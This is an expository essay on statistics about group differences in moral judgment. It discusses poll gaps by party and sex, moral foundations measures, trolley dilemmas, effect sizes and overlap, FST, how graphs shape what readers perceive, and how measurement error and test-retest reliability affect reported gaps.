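# How large group differences in moral judgment are beside the variation within groups

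## What is compared when groups differ in moral judgment

People disagree about right and wrong partly along lines of party, sex, age and religion. Psychologists and pollsters usually study these differences by comparing group averages, which leaves out the disagreement among members of the same group. How much this leaves out depends on the grouping and the moral question.

In the United States, for example, women and men differ widely on whether abortion is morally acceptable. In May 2026, Gallup (2026) telephoned a random sample of about 1,000 adults and asked whether various practices were morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of whether they should be legal. Among women, 56% called abortion acceptable and 37% called it wrong. Among men, 39% called it acceptable and 49% called it wrong. *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion* (Hogenboom-Jones, 2026) notes that the gap between the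 sexes on whether abortion should be legal is also unusually wide at present. Even so, many men gave the same answer as most women, and many women gave the answer that was more common among men. The assumption that every woman accepts abortion and every man condemns it would be wrong about 44% of the women and just over half of the men.

Party is a better guide. In the same poll, 73% of Democrats called abortion acceptable and 74% of Republicans called it wrong, so assuming that a person shares their party's majority view would still fail for about a quarter of each party.

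Figures like these raise two questions. The first is how large the gaps between groups are compared with the within-group spread, meaning how much members of one group differ from each other. The second is how much of that spread is lost when a single value, such as the group's average or majority view, stands for every member. The answer to the second can differ between two groups in the same comparison. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans on the death penalty in July 2026, 84% of Republicans and people leaning Republican were in favor, while Democrats and people leaning Democratic split 51% to 48% in favor. Saying that each group favors the death penalty is therefore accurate for most of the Republican group but wrong about nearly half of the Democratic group.

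### Five ways of measuring moral judgment

Much of the evidence on group differences comes from the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ). It is based on moral foundations theory, according to which people everywhere have intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity but give them different weight. The standard questionnaire has 30 items in two halves. In the relevance half, respondents rate from 0 to 5 how much various considerations, such as "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" (a care item), matter to their thinking about right and wrong. In the judgment half, they agree or disagree with statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed" (a purity item). Researchers then average each person's answers into one score per foundation.

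The developers meant the judgment half to capture judgments in particular contexts, but *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* fairly objects that the statements in that half are not really specific to any context. The fairness score is also ambiguous, because someone who wants equal shares for all and someone who wants rewards to match contributions can both score high on it. Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, therefore built a successor, the MFQ-2, with separate scores for equality and proportionality. A difference between groups in the old fairness score may not appear in either of the new scores.

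Schwartz's value portraits, named after the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, measure values less directly. Respondents read a short description of another person and rate how similar that person is to them, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, analyzed answers to a short version with one portrait for each of ten types of value. The portrait for stimulation reads: "Adventure and taking risks are important to this person; to have an exciting life". Not all of these values are moral in the ordinary sense, since a person can love adventure without thinking that cautious people do anything wrong.

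Hanel and colleagues took the portraits from the World Values Survey, a long-running series of national surveys. It also includes a set of "justifiable" items, in which respondents rate on a ten-point scale whether acts such as abortion, homosexuality, stealing and a man beating his wife can ever be justified. Gallup's question about what is morally acceptable is similar, but has two main answers instead of ten.

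Sacrificial dilemmas narrow the question to a single case in which harming one person would save several. The best known are variants of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a large man into the trolley's path. Loop falls between the two because diverting the trolley kills one worker, as in Switch, but his body stops it, as in Footbridge. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) found that on average across countries, 81% of participants would make the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge.

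Lastly, some studies use forced choices between two outcomes. The largest collection comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023) asked respondents which of two everyday misdeeds was worse, for instance a man lying about how many days he has taken off work or a man leaving his dog out in the rain as a punishment. Respondents could also answer that the two were about the same, so the choice was not strictly forced.

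### Principles, verdicts and choices

The MFQ and the value portraits record which general principles people say matter to them. The "justifiable" items record judgments about a kind of act, while sacrificial dilemmas usually record a judgment about a single case. A forced choice records only which of two options a person prefers or condemns more.

The boundaries are not perfectly clean, and small changes in the question can move an answer across them. Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016), in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, studied how permissible people found such sacrifices. Awad and colleagues showed two outcomes side by side and asked what the man in the picture should do, which is close to a forced choice. Someone might think a sacrifice is permissible but not obligatory.

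A gap between groups on one instrument need not appear on another, partly because questions about principles leave respondents to imagine the cases. As Blumenau and Lauderdale point out, when asked how much a lack of respect for authority matters, one person may picture a child being rude to a parent and another a soldier refusing an order. Conservatives may tend to picture different cases from liberals. People reflecting on their own morality may also favor principles that support the political positions they already hold. Asking for a verdict on a concrete case leaves less room for both effects.

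Forced choices also don't measure how strict a person is overall. Suppose one group finds both lying at work and mistreating a dog appalling, and another finds both fairly trivial. Ratings would show a large gap between the groups, but a forced choice would show none if both groups think mistreating the dog is worse. The opposite can also happen, because two people who give both care and authority the top rating may choose differently when they have to pick one.

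Blumenau and Lauderdale tested the contrast between principles and verdicts using the same format for both. In one survey, 2,375 Americans compared pairs drawn from 74 concrete misdeeds. In another, 2,321 Americans compared pairs of MFQ items, choosing the one they agreed with more or found more relevant to their moral thinking. The estimated correlation between the left's and the right's ordering of the items was 0.91 for the misdeeds and 0.35 for the MFQ items, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Between strong liberals and strong conservatives, it was 0.82 for the misdeeds and 0.05 for the MFQ items. The MFQ estimates are rough because the questionnaire has only 30 items, but in both comparisons the uncertainty intervals for misdeeds and principles do not overlap.

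I would not conclude from this that the MFQ gap is an illusion.

The misdeeds came from a set written to avoid overtly political content, which largely excluded the acts that divide the parties most. The misdeeds also ranged from minor to very serious, and two groups will tend to rank such a list similarly even if they differ over many items in the middle. The correlation is between group averages, so it does not measure disagreement within the left or within the right.

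When the instrument stays the same, the size of a group difference also depends on which acts respondents judge. No single number therefore measures how far men and women, or Democrats and Republicans, differ morally. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, an article on the May 2026 poll, reports that Democrats are 55 points more likely than Republicans to accept abortion, and the gap is the same for changing one's gender. The parties barely differ on extramarital affairs and human cloning, and Republicans are 43 points more accepting of the death penalty. Men and women are 17 points apart on abortion but only 4 points apart on changing one's gender, which 38% of women and 34% of men accept.

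The wording of a question also matters. In Gallup's poll, 52% of Americans called the death penalty morally acceptable. Two months later, 68% told Pew Research Center that it is morally justified "when someone commits a crime like murder". Some of the difference may come from how the pollsters reached people, since Pew's question got 61% agreement by telephone in January 2020 and 66% in its main survey that month. But the wording also differed, since Gallup didn't specify a crime.

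People can reach the same verdict for different reasons. A person may refuse to push the man in Footbridge because they respect the rule against killing, care less about how many people are saved, or are generally reluctant to act. Comparing only the verdicts of men and women would not show which of these tendencies differ. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research that separates them, reports that women were more sensitive to moral norms than men, with no consistent difference in sensitivity to consequences.

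### Chosen and unchosen groups

People often choose a party because of their moral views, but they do not choose their sex or age. Someone who thinks abortion is gravely wrong has a reason to become a Republican, and every person who moves for that reason widens the gap between the parties without changing anyone's mind about abortion. A difference between men and women on abortion does not arise this way. Religion falls in between, since many people keep the religion they were raised in, while others convert or leave, sometimes over moral questions.

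If researchers sorted people by their verdict on abortion and then compared the two groups on abortion, the groups would differ completely and there would be no variation within either. Sorting people by party also sorts them by their moral views, though to a much lesser degree. A larger gap for party than for sex therefore does not by itself show that parties shape moral judgment more than sex does.

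Researchers dispute how much of the party gap arises in this way. Moral foundations theorists treat moral intuitions as a cause of political positions. Blumenau and Lauderdale cite 2019 work by Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith in which changes in ideology predicted later changes in moral attitudes, but not the reverse. Resolving the dispute would help explain why the gap exists but would not change its size or how well a party label predicts what a given member thinks.

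The size of a group difference depends on which groups researchers compare. Comparing only Democrats with Republicans leaves out independents, 49% of whom call abortion acceptable, the same as the national figure. By age, 68% of Americans aged 18 to 34 call it acceptable, compared with 47% of those aged 35 to 54 and 37% of those aged 55 and over. Comparing only the youngest and oldest groups gives a gap of 31 points, while the middle group is 21 points from the youngest and 10 from the oldest.

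### Significance and size

Many published comparisons report that a gap is statistically significant, meaning that a gap at least as large would rarely appear in a sample if the groups did not differ in the population. Significance concerns the evidence for a gap and depends heavily on sample size. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a sample a hundred times larger can detect a gap a tenth of the size.

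Gallup asked about 750 people about each practice and reports a margin of error of 5 points. That implies a margin of roughly 10 points for comparing men with women, who each make up about half the sample. The 17-point gap on abortion is well above that margin, while the 4-point gap on changing one's gender is below it. Hanel and colleagues had 86,272 respondents. In a simple random sample of that size, a gap between the sexes of less than one percentage point would be statistically significant. If 51% of women and 50% of men accepted some practice, the survey could detect the difference, but knowing a person's sex would barely help anyone guess that person's view.

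The gap between Switch and Loop shows the same dependence on sample size, although it is a difference between two dilemmas rather than two groups of people. Awad and colleagues describe an earlier project that covered 19 countries. In 11 of them, support for the sacrifice was significantly higher in Switch than in Loop, and the median sample was 149 people per dilemma. In six countries support was higher in Switch, but not significantly, with a median sample of 59. In the remaining two it was lower in Switch, also not significantly, with a median of 39. In Awad and colleagues' own much larger dataset, support was higher in Switch in all 42 countries.

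Two groups can look much alike even when the evidence that they differ is overwhelming. In an example from Hanel and colleagues, Yemenis trusted science more than Americans did by about half a standard deviation, and the probability of such a result by chance was below one in ten thousand. Yet about 80% of the responses were common to both groups. A larger sample would lower the probability further but leave the overlap roughly the same. The same arithmetic applies to moral judgments.

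## How a gap between groups is set against the spread within them

Suppose that on a ten-point scale women rate abortion one point more justifiable than men do. That gap would separate the sexes almost completely if nearly all women gave one rating and nearly all men gave another, but it would be hard to notice if the ratings of both sexes ran across the whole scale. Researchers therefore divide the gap by the standard deviation within the groups, which measures how far people typically are from their own group's average, to get the standardized difference, d. A one-point gap gives d = 0.5 if the standard deviation is 2, and d = 1 if it is 1.

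Because d is a ratio, it can grow when the averages move apart or when the members of each group become more alike. Random error in people's answers widens the measured spread and so makes d smaller.

### The same gap in other units

A value such as d = 0.5 is hard to picture. *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities* (Del Giudice, 2022) collects formulas that convert d into more familiar quantities. The formulas assume that scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, and that both groups have the same standard deviation.

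The between-group share is the fraction of total variance that comes from the difference between the group averages. Variance is the standard deviation squared. If the two groups are equally large, each group's average lies d/2 within-group standard deviations from the overall average. This adds d²/4 to the within-group variance, which is 1 in these units. The share is d²/4 divided by 1 + d²/4, which simplifies to d²/(d² + 4).

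Overlap is the percentage of one group's distribution that coincides with the other's. If two bell curves have equal width and their averages are d standard deviations apart, they cross at the midpoint, d/2 standard deviations from each average. The area they share consists of the higher group's tail below that point and the lower group's tail above it. Overlap is therefore 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ(−d/2) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies more than d/2 standard deviations below its average.

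The chance that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group is Φ(d/√2). We divide d by √2 because the variances of the two people's scores add up, so the difference between the scores has a standard deviation √2 times the one within each group.

| d | Between-group share | Overlap | Chance that a member of the higher group outscores one of the lower | Average distance between members of different groups, in standard deviations |
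|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 92% | 56% | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 80% | 64% | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 14% | 69% | 71% | 1.30 |
| 1.0 | 20% | 62% | 76% | 1.40 |

The last column is probably the easiest to picture. Two random members of the same group differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. At d = 0.5, two people from different groups differ by 1.20, about 6% more, so people should expect to disagree only slightly more with a stranger from the other group than with one from their own. Even at d = 1, the average difference is only about a quarter larger than within a group.

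The between-group share of variance can make a gap look smaller than it is. Del Giudice warns that readers tend to dismiss small percentages of variance as trivial even when the difference matters. At d = 0.5 the share is only 6%, yet a member of the higher group outscores a member of the lower group in 64% of pairings. Because the share depends on the square of d, doubling d from 0.5 to 1 more than triples it.

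The share of variance that lies between groups also depends on their relative sizes, while d and overlap do not. If one group makes up only 5% of the population, as a small religious denomination might, d = 1 gives a share of about 4.5%, compared with 20% for two groups of equal size. A low share for a small minority therefore doesn't mean that its views are close to the majority's.

Two groups can overlap heavily even when people within each group disagree. If half the women and half the men in a country approved of euthanasia, the two groups would overlap completely, but two people picked at random would still have an even chance of disagreeing. Overlap measures only how little of the disagreement is due to a difference between the groups.

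### Yes/no answers and FST

Many surveys record only whether people approve of something. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another, equally large group approve. Overall approval is then 55%. The variance of a yes/no answer is the proportion who approve multiplied by the proportion who do not, which here is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Each group lies 5 percentage points from the overall figure, so the variance between the groups is 0.05² = 0.0025, or about 1% of the total. The overlap is 90%, because at least 50% of each group approve and at least 40% do not.

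When two groups are equally large and overall approval is close to half, the between-group share is roughly the square of the gap. The 17-point gap between women and men on abortion in Gallup's poll then corresponds to a share of about 3%, and the 55-point gap between Democrats and Republicans to about 30%. Because the gap is squared, the party gap's share is about ten times as large even though the gap itself is only about three times as wide.

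Economists often use FST, an index borrowed from population genetics. *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) defines it using the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers. This chance is 1 minus the sum of the squared proportions of people giving each answer. FST is the difference between this chance in the whole population and its average within groups, divided by the chance in the whole population.

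In the example, two members of the first group answer differently with probability 0.48 and two members of the second with probability 0.50, so the average is 0.49. Two people drawn from the combined population answer differently with probability 0.495. FST is therefore (0.495 − 0.49)/0.495, again about 1%. For yes/no questions, FST and the between-group share are always equal.

FST can be misleading when a question has more than two possible answers. Desmet and colleagues give the example of two equally large groups and a question with four answers. In one society, 10% of the first group choose answer a and 90% choose b, while the second group does the reverse. FST is 0.64. In another society, the first group splits evenly between a and b, and the second splits evenly between c and d. The two groups have no answers in common, but FST is only 0.33 because answers vary so much within each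 group.

The problem seems to matter little in practice. Across the 76 countries that Desmet and colleagues studied, FST had a correlation of 0.98 with another index that does not have it. FST also ignores the order of the answers. On a ten-point scale, it treats ratings of 7 and 8 as no closer than ratings of 1 and 10, so it can differ from the between-group share of variance calculated from the same answers.

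The average FST between ethnic groups within a country was 1.2%, compared with 7.4% between countries. The questions covered norms, values and attitudes in general, but the figure for ethnic groups was between 1% and 1.7% in every category, including religion and morals. Ethnicity still significantly predicted answers to 43% of the questions in a separate analysis that controlled for age, sex, education and income. Civil conflict was also more likely in countries where ethnicity and values overlapped more. That association cannot establish that the overlap causes conflict, but it is a reason not to assume that a share of 1% or 2% is unimportant.

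### Twenty-two variables in sixty countries

Hanel and colleagues calculated overlap for a much wider set of groupings, using answers from 60 countries on 22 variables. Ten were the value portraits, and three were scales built from the "justifiable" items, one each for personal and sexual conduct, dishonest or illegal acts, and violence. The other nine covered subjects such as trust in strangers, views of science, and left–right political position.

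They grouped respondents by sex, birth cohort (ten groups), religious denomination (seven), education (nine levels), income (ten levels) and country, then compared every pair of groups within each category. For each variable, this gave one comparison for sex, 45 for age, 21 for religion and 1,770 for country.

Hanel and colleagues reported overlap along with what they call the absolute effect, the difference between the two groups' medians as a percentage of the largest difference the scale allows. On a scale from 1 to 6, a difference of half a point is an absolute effect of 10%. They added this measure because two groups can overlap little and still hold broadly the same view. On trust in science, India and Libya overlapped by only 42%, but the median respondent in each country was on the trusting side of the scale.

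| Grouping | Average overlap | Average absolute effect | Smallest overlap | Where the smallest overlap occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97% | 3% | 90% | Stimulation as a value: women and men |
| Age | 96% | 4% | 65% | Stimulation as a value: people born in 1946 or earlier and people born after 1990 |
| Income | 96% | 4% | 79% | Left–right position: second-lowest and highest income groups |
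| Education | 96% | 2% | 74% | Personal and sexual conduct: least and most educated |
| Religion | 91% | 5% | 66% | Violence: Evangelicals and Hindus |
| Country | 84% | 14% | 6% | Personal and sexual conduct: Pakistan and the most permissive countries, the Netherlands and Sweden |

The average overlap across all groupings and variables was 93%. A second survey, of 54,082 people in 29 European countries, gave similar results. Hanel and colleagues conclude that the similarities between groups generally far outweigh the differences.

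The 93% average probably overstates how much groups overlap in moral judgment. Only three of the 22 variables directly measure whether people think an act can be justified, and the smallest overlaps for education, religion and country were on those scales. Political position was one of the variables but was not used to group people, so the average includes no comparison between parties or between liberals and conservatives.

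Averaging over pairs also hides the larger gaps. Among ten birth cohorts, the average pair is fewer than four steps apart, while the most distant pair is nine steps apart. The 96% for age therefore mixes many comparisons between people born around the same time with a few between the oldest and the youngest. Sex has only one pair to compare, so its figure does not mix near and distant groups.

Pooling all 60 countries also complicates the comparison of women with men. The spread among women includes the differences between women in Pakistan and women in Sweden, which makes any gap between the sexes look smaller relative to that spread. If differences between countries made up a third of the variance within each sex, removing them would increase a gap of d = 0.50 to d = 0.61 and lower the overlap from 80% to 76%. Pooling may instead exaggerate gaps between religions. Hindus and Evangelicals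 mostly live in different countries, so some of the difference between them on violence may have little to do with religion.

The absolute effect has a weakness, because medians on a short scale move in jumps. By this measure, men and women differed by 20% on stimulation, because the men's median answer was 3 and the women's was 4. Their averages were 3.49 and 3.87, a difference of less than 8% of the scale. The measure doesn't work for yes/no questions, because if 51% of one group and 49% of another approved, the medians would be at opposite ends of the scale.

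### Where similarity ends

Hanel and colleagues call two groups more different than similar when their overlap is below 50% and the absolute effect is above 50%. They call the groups more similar than different when the overlap is above 50% and the absolute effect is below 50%, and treat all other cases as undetermined. Only 0.66% of the comparisons fell in the first category, and all of them were between countries.

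This is weak evidence of similarity, because a gap has to be very large to meet those conditions. Under the normal curve, overlap falls to 50% only when d reaches 1.35. At d = 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, the overlap is still 69%. W. W. Norton's *Methods Used to Study Sex/Gender Similarities and Differences*, a textbook chapter, uses that figure to argue that a large effect does not make women and men two completely distinct groups. The argument is correct, but it would apply to almost any psychological difference between the sexes. In two major reviews that Del Giudice cites, only about 1% to 2% of the sex differences exceeded d = 1.

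Height is a useful test of the rule. Del Giudice puts the difference between men and women at d = 1.63, which implies an overlap of about 42%. Height has no fixed maximum, but Hanel and colleagues suggest that in such cases researchers could use the range that covers, say, 99% of people. The absolute effect for height is then only about 25%, so men and women would not count as more different than similar even in height.

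The overlap percentage also depends on the denominator. The usual definition divides the area the two distributions share by the area of one distribution. Many researchers instead divide it by the total area that the two distributions cover together, which lowers the figure at d = 0.5 from 80% to 67%. By that definition, overlap falls to 50% at d = 0.86 instead of 1.35. In a dataset that Hanel and colleagues used in one of their experiments, liberals and conservatives differed by 0.86 on the importance of avoiding harm, so their overlap is 67% by the usual definition and 50% by the other.

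The labels "small", "medium" and "large" for d values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are also conventions. The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed them for planning the size of a study when nobody knew what effect to expect, and he warned that their meaning depends on the subject and the method. Del Giudice calls this perhaps one of the least successful warnings in the history of statistics. For many practical purposes, even a "large" difference is small. Someone guessing people's sex from a trait with d = 0.8 would be right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

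The disagreement over whether women and men are similar or different is therefore partly about presentation. Eagly and Revelle (2022), in *Understanding the Magnitude of Psychological Differences Between Women and Men*, argue that both claims can validly describe the same data, partly because gaps grow when researchers combine many items into one measure. Results also depend on which sources a review includes. One review they describe found an average d of 0.21, while another, which added sources such as crime statistics and large surveys, found 0.43.

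### Differences at the extremes

Overlap mostly reflects people near the middle of the distributions, but sometimes only the extremes matter. Suppose people join a campaign to ban a practice only if they condemn it at least two standard deviations more strongly than the average for the more lenient group. About 2.3% of that group would join. If the stricter group's average is half a standard deviation higher, about 6.7% of that group would join. With groups of equal size, about three out of four campaigners would come from the stricter group, although the two distributions overlap by 80%.

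Del Giudice calls the ratio between the percentages of each group above a threshold a tail ratio. At d = 0.5, it is 1.94 for a threshold one standard deviation above the lower group's average, 2.94 for two and 4.60 for three. Someone who knew the two groups only from their activists would greatly overestimate how far apart ordinary members are.

Tails can differ even when the averages are identical. If two groups have the same average but the variance of one is 20% larger, their distributions overlap by about 96%. But at each end of the scale, the more varied group has about 1.5 times as many members beyond two standard deviations, and 2.3 times as many beyond three. It would therefore supply most of both the strictest and the most lenient people.

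These figures depend heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution, which moral ratings often violate. In 28 of the 60 countries that Hanel and colleagues studied, the median answer on the violence scale was the lowest possible rating. When so many answers are at one end, a tail ratio calculated from d is unreliable, and it is better to count how many members of each group chose the extreme answers. Del Giudice also describes relative distribution methods, which plot the ratio of one group to the other at every point of the scale and so need no threshold.

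### What readers see in a graph

Published graphs often show group averages without the spread around them. Hanel and colleagues ran four experiments on how the form of a graph affects readers. In the first, 291 people saw graphs of two invented groups and rated the groups' similarity from 0 to 100. When the groups differed by d = 0.5, an overlap of 80%, the average rating was 78 among people who saw overlapping bell curves, 65 among those who saw bars on a shortened vertical axis, and 57 among those who saw overlaid histograms.

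Hanel and colleagues treat the overlap as the correct answer and conclude that the curves made readers more accurate. But participants were rating similarity, not estimating a percentage, so a rating of 65 was not necessarily a mistake. The histograms also showed the spread and still produced the lowest ratings, which casts some doubt on the idea that readers only need to see the spread.

The second experiment used real data on the values of British and Polish people, whose answers overlapped by 88% on average. The 251 British participants gave an average similarity rating of 68 when they saw curves, 74 when they saw bars on a full axis, and 26 when they saw bars on a shortened axis. The full-axis bars did not show how individuals varied either, so the shortened axis seems to explain most of the drop. It also affected attitudes. Participants who saw the shortened bars rated a typical Polish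 person 68 out of 100, compared with 77 for the other two formats. In a third experiment, 54 high school students rated the similarity of the two nations' values at 70 after seeing a radar chart, which displays all ten values in one figure, and at 31 after seeing separate bar charts.

The last experiment, the closest to moral judgment, used moral foundations scores from 21,933 liberals and 4,128 conservatives. The two groups' actual overlap ranged from 67% for harm to 37% for purity. American participants rated the groups' similarity at 49 after seeing curves, 40 after seeing a line graph and 17 after seeing shortened bars. A low rating would have been reasonable for purity, but the shortened bars made the groups look almost completely different even on moral concerns where their scores mostly overlapped.

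*How the manner in which data is visualized affects and corrects (mis)perceptions* (Tartaglione and de-Wit, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, in which 6,603 people in Britain and the United States saw how opposing political camps had answered a question about immigration and the economy. They were asked directly what percentage of the two groups shared the same opinion. The actual overlap was 63% between Leave and Remain supporters in Britain and 71% between Republicans and Democrats in the United States.

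Participants who saw no graph guessed about 44% in Britain and 43% in the United States, and bars on a shortened axis left the estimates almost unchanged. Full-axis bars raised them to 51% and 54%, and icon arrays marking the shared answers raised them to about 55% in both countries. All of these estimates were below the actual overlap. Some of the shortfall may come from the question's wording, since "share the same opinion" could also mean the chance that two people agree, which is usually lower than the overlap. Tartaglione and de-Wit also report that their earlier work found little effect on partisan behavior and inconsistent evidence that the changes in perception last.

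Leaving out the spread can also change how readers explain a gap. In *Dispersion vs Disparity*, Holder and Xiong (2022) showed 329 Americans the wages of restaurant servers in four groups, either as bars showing each group's average or as dots showing each person's wage, with the average marked. Participants then rated explanations such as one group working harder than another, although neither graph contained evidence about causes. Those who saw bars agreed about 7 points more, on a 100-point scale, with explanations that credited or blamed the group members. Agreement with explanations based on outside circumstances, such as working in a more expensive restaurant, did not differ significantly between the graphs.

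## What the spread within a group consists of

The standardized difference compares the gap between groups with the spread within them, but some of that spread is not disagreement between people. A woman might rate lying to a friend 7 out of 10 for wrongness today and 5 next week without having thought about it in between. If each person answers a survey only once, researchers cannot distinguish this wavering from a difference between two women with settled views.

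In an extreme case, all of the apparent diversity within a group could come from individuals wavering. Suppose every member is equally torn about euthanasia and would call it acceptable on four days out of five. A poll would show an 80–20 split, and two random members would disagree 32% of the time, even though their views don't differ in any lasting way.

Ratings of an act can vary within a group for four reasons. Some people are stricter than others about most things. Some react unusually to the particular act, perhaps because it is a lie and a friend once lied to them. Some use the answer scale differently, so two people who condemn a lie equally can mark it 7 and 10. The rest is error, the part of an answer that would change if the same person answered again.

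### Separating the parts

Asking each person one question once shows only the total spread of answers. To divide that spread into its components, researchers need many people to judge many cases, and to judge the same cases again later. Suppose a large sample of women rate the wrongness of several acts on a ten-point scale in two successive weeks. For each act, their ratings have a variance of 4 each week (a standard deviation of 2). The researchers then calculate covariances, which measure how far two sets of ratings rise and fall together across people.

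The covariance between ratings of two different acts made in different weeks is 0.8. It comes from a lasting tendency to rate acts in general high or low, so this tendency accounts for 0.8 of the variance of 4, or 20%. The covariance between ratings of the same act in the two weeks is 2.4. It includes the general tendency and any lasting reaction to that particular act, so these reactions account for 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6, or 40%. The remaining 1.6 did not recur in the second week and counts as error.

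Researchers usually estimate all of these variance components at once with a statistical model. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* describes such a model for ratings of artworks and faces, with terms for the judges, the things they judged, the two test sessions and each pairing of these. The pairing of judge and session, for example, captures the effect of someone being in a generous mood on one of the days. Error and a person's reaction to a particular case both show up as an unexpectedly high or low rating of that case. Without a second session, researchers can't separate the two and may mistake noise for personal conviction.

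The model also has a component for the cases themselves, since nearly everyone thinks murder is worse than a small lie. Even though people agree on this, it adds to the total variance of the ratings. Differences between people will therefore account for a smaller percentage of the variance in a study that mixes trivial and terrible acts than in a study of similar acts, even if people disagree just as much in both.

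### How error shrinks a gap

How much random error shrinks d depends on the reliability of the ratings, meaning the fraction of the within-group variance that is stable. Error leaves the group averages where they were, and the stable standard deviation equals the observed one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. It follows that

observed d = true d × √reliability.

Now suppose that men rate each act 0.4 points lower than women, with the same spread. On a single act, d is 0.4/2 = 0.2. If the researchers want to compare the general attitudes of men and women, only 20% of the variance is relevant, so the true d is 0.2/√0.2, or 0.45.

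Averaging each person's ratings over ten acts brings d most of the way to 0.45, its value for the general attitude alone. The general attitude shifts all ten ratings in the same direction, so its variance stays at 0.8. The other 3.2 consists of particular reactions and error, which partly cancel out, so averaging cuts it to 0.32. The total variance is then 1.12, of which the general attitude makes up 71%, and d becomes 0.45 × √0.71 = 0.38.

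| What the researchers compare | Variance within each group | d | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating of one act | 4.00 | 0.20 | 92% |
| Stable views of that one act | 2.40 | 0.26 | 90% |
| Average rating of ten acts | 1.12 | 0.38 | 85% |
| General attitude, measured perfectly | 0.80 | 0.45 | 82% |

The same men and women look more similar on some instruments than on others, although the gap is 0.4 points in every row. Which row is correct depends on the question. Someone studying how far the sexes differ over abortion should remove only the error, because a person's particular feelings about abortion are part of the disagreement. Someone studying general strictness should remove those feelings too. A study that reports d = 0.45 for general strictness has not shown that men and women differ that much over any single act.

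In the example, the gap between the groups is also the same for every act. If men were instead more lenient than women about some acts and stricter about others, the differences would partly cancel in the average, and a long questionnaire could make the groups look more alike than a single question does.

On yes/no questions, by contrast, error shrinks the gap itself. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another really accept a practice, but 8% of people on each side of the question give the wrong answer by mistake or on a whim. A poll would then find about 58% and 42%, a gap of about 17 points instead of 20.

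The effect of a longer questionnaire on d depends on how strongly its items correlate. *The effect of faith in intuition on moral judgment* describes ratings of 24 behaviors on a seven-point scale. Twelve were ambiguous, such as eating a pet dog that a car had killed, and twelve were clearly harmful, such as murder or cheating on a partner. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how closely the items in one sitting agree, was 0.93 for the ambiguous behaviors and 0.91 for the harmful ones.

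An alpha that high implies that a common attitude accounted for about half the variance of a typical item, rather than the 20% in the example. A gap of d = 0.2 on one such item would grow only to about 0.27 on a ten-item average. But the two sets of twelve had a correlation of just 0.38, so people who were strict about the ambiguous acts were not necessarily strict about the harmful ones, and a "general" attitude may cover only one kind of act.

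### Reliability of moral foundations scores

The most direct way to measure error is to give people the same questionnaire twice. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) cites two sets of retest correlations for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, one from Graham and colleagues, who developed the questionnaire, and one from Curry and colleagues. The last column of the table applies the correction to a gap of 0.5.

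| Foundation | Retest correlation, Graham and colleagues | Retest correlation, Curry and colleagues | True d if the observed d is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.59 to 0.70 |
| Fairness | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.61 to 0.74 |
| Loyalty | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Authority | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 to 0.65 |
| Purity | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.58 |

In both sets, purity scores are the most reliable and fairness scores the least. Two groups that differed equally on both would therefore seem to differ more on purity. With Curry and colleagues' figures, a true gap of 0.6 would appear as 0.52 on purity and 0.41 on fairness.

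Retest correlations and Cronbach's alpha treat different things as error. Someone's unusual reaction to one statement will probably recur on the retest, so it raises the retest correlation, but it lowers alpha because the person's other answers do not match it. A bad mood can have the opposite effect, since it may push all of one day's answers in the same direction and be gone a week later. In the example of the ten acts, alpha would be 0.71 and the retest correlation 0.86. Correcting a foundation score with its retest correlation therefore removes the wavering but keeps people's reactions to individual statements.

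A low retest correlation could also mean that people changed their views. If views drifted steadily, the correlation should fall as the interval grows. *Moralized Rationality* tests this for a scale that measures how far people see relying on logic and evidence as a moral matter. The correlation was 0.75 after two months and 0.79 after four, which suggests that most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation was measurement error rather than change. But the study retested only about a hundred people at each interval, and attitudes to rationality may be steadier than attitudes to current controversies.

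### Stability of dilemma judgments

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also ran their own retest with sacrificial dilemmas. They asked 288 people, nearly all from the United Kingdom, whether someone should cause one death to save five in each of six stories. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", and judged the same stories again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names in the second round to make the stories harder to recognize.

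The correlation between the two rounds averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 across the dilemmas. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint. Across the six dilemmas, 54% of participants made at least one such reversal.

Few of these changes seem to have come from reflection. When 241 of the participants judged the stories a third time, people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing a dilemma, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Some of the repeated changes may come from people whose real view lies near the middle of the scale, where a small shift can reverse the verdict.

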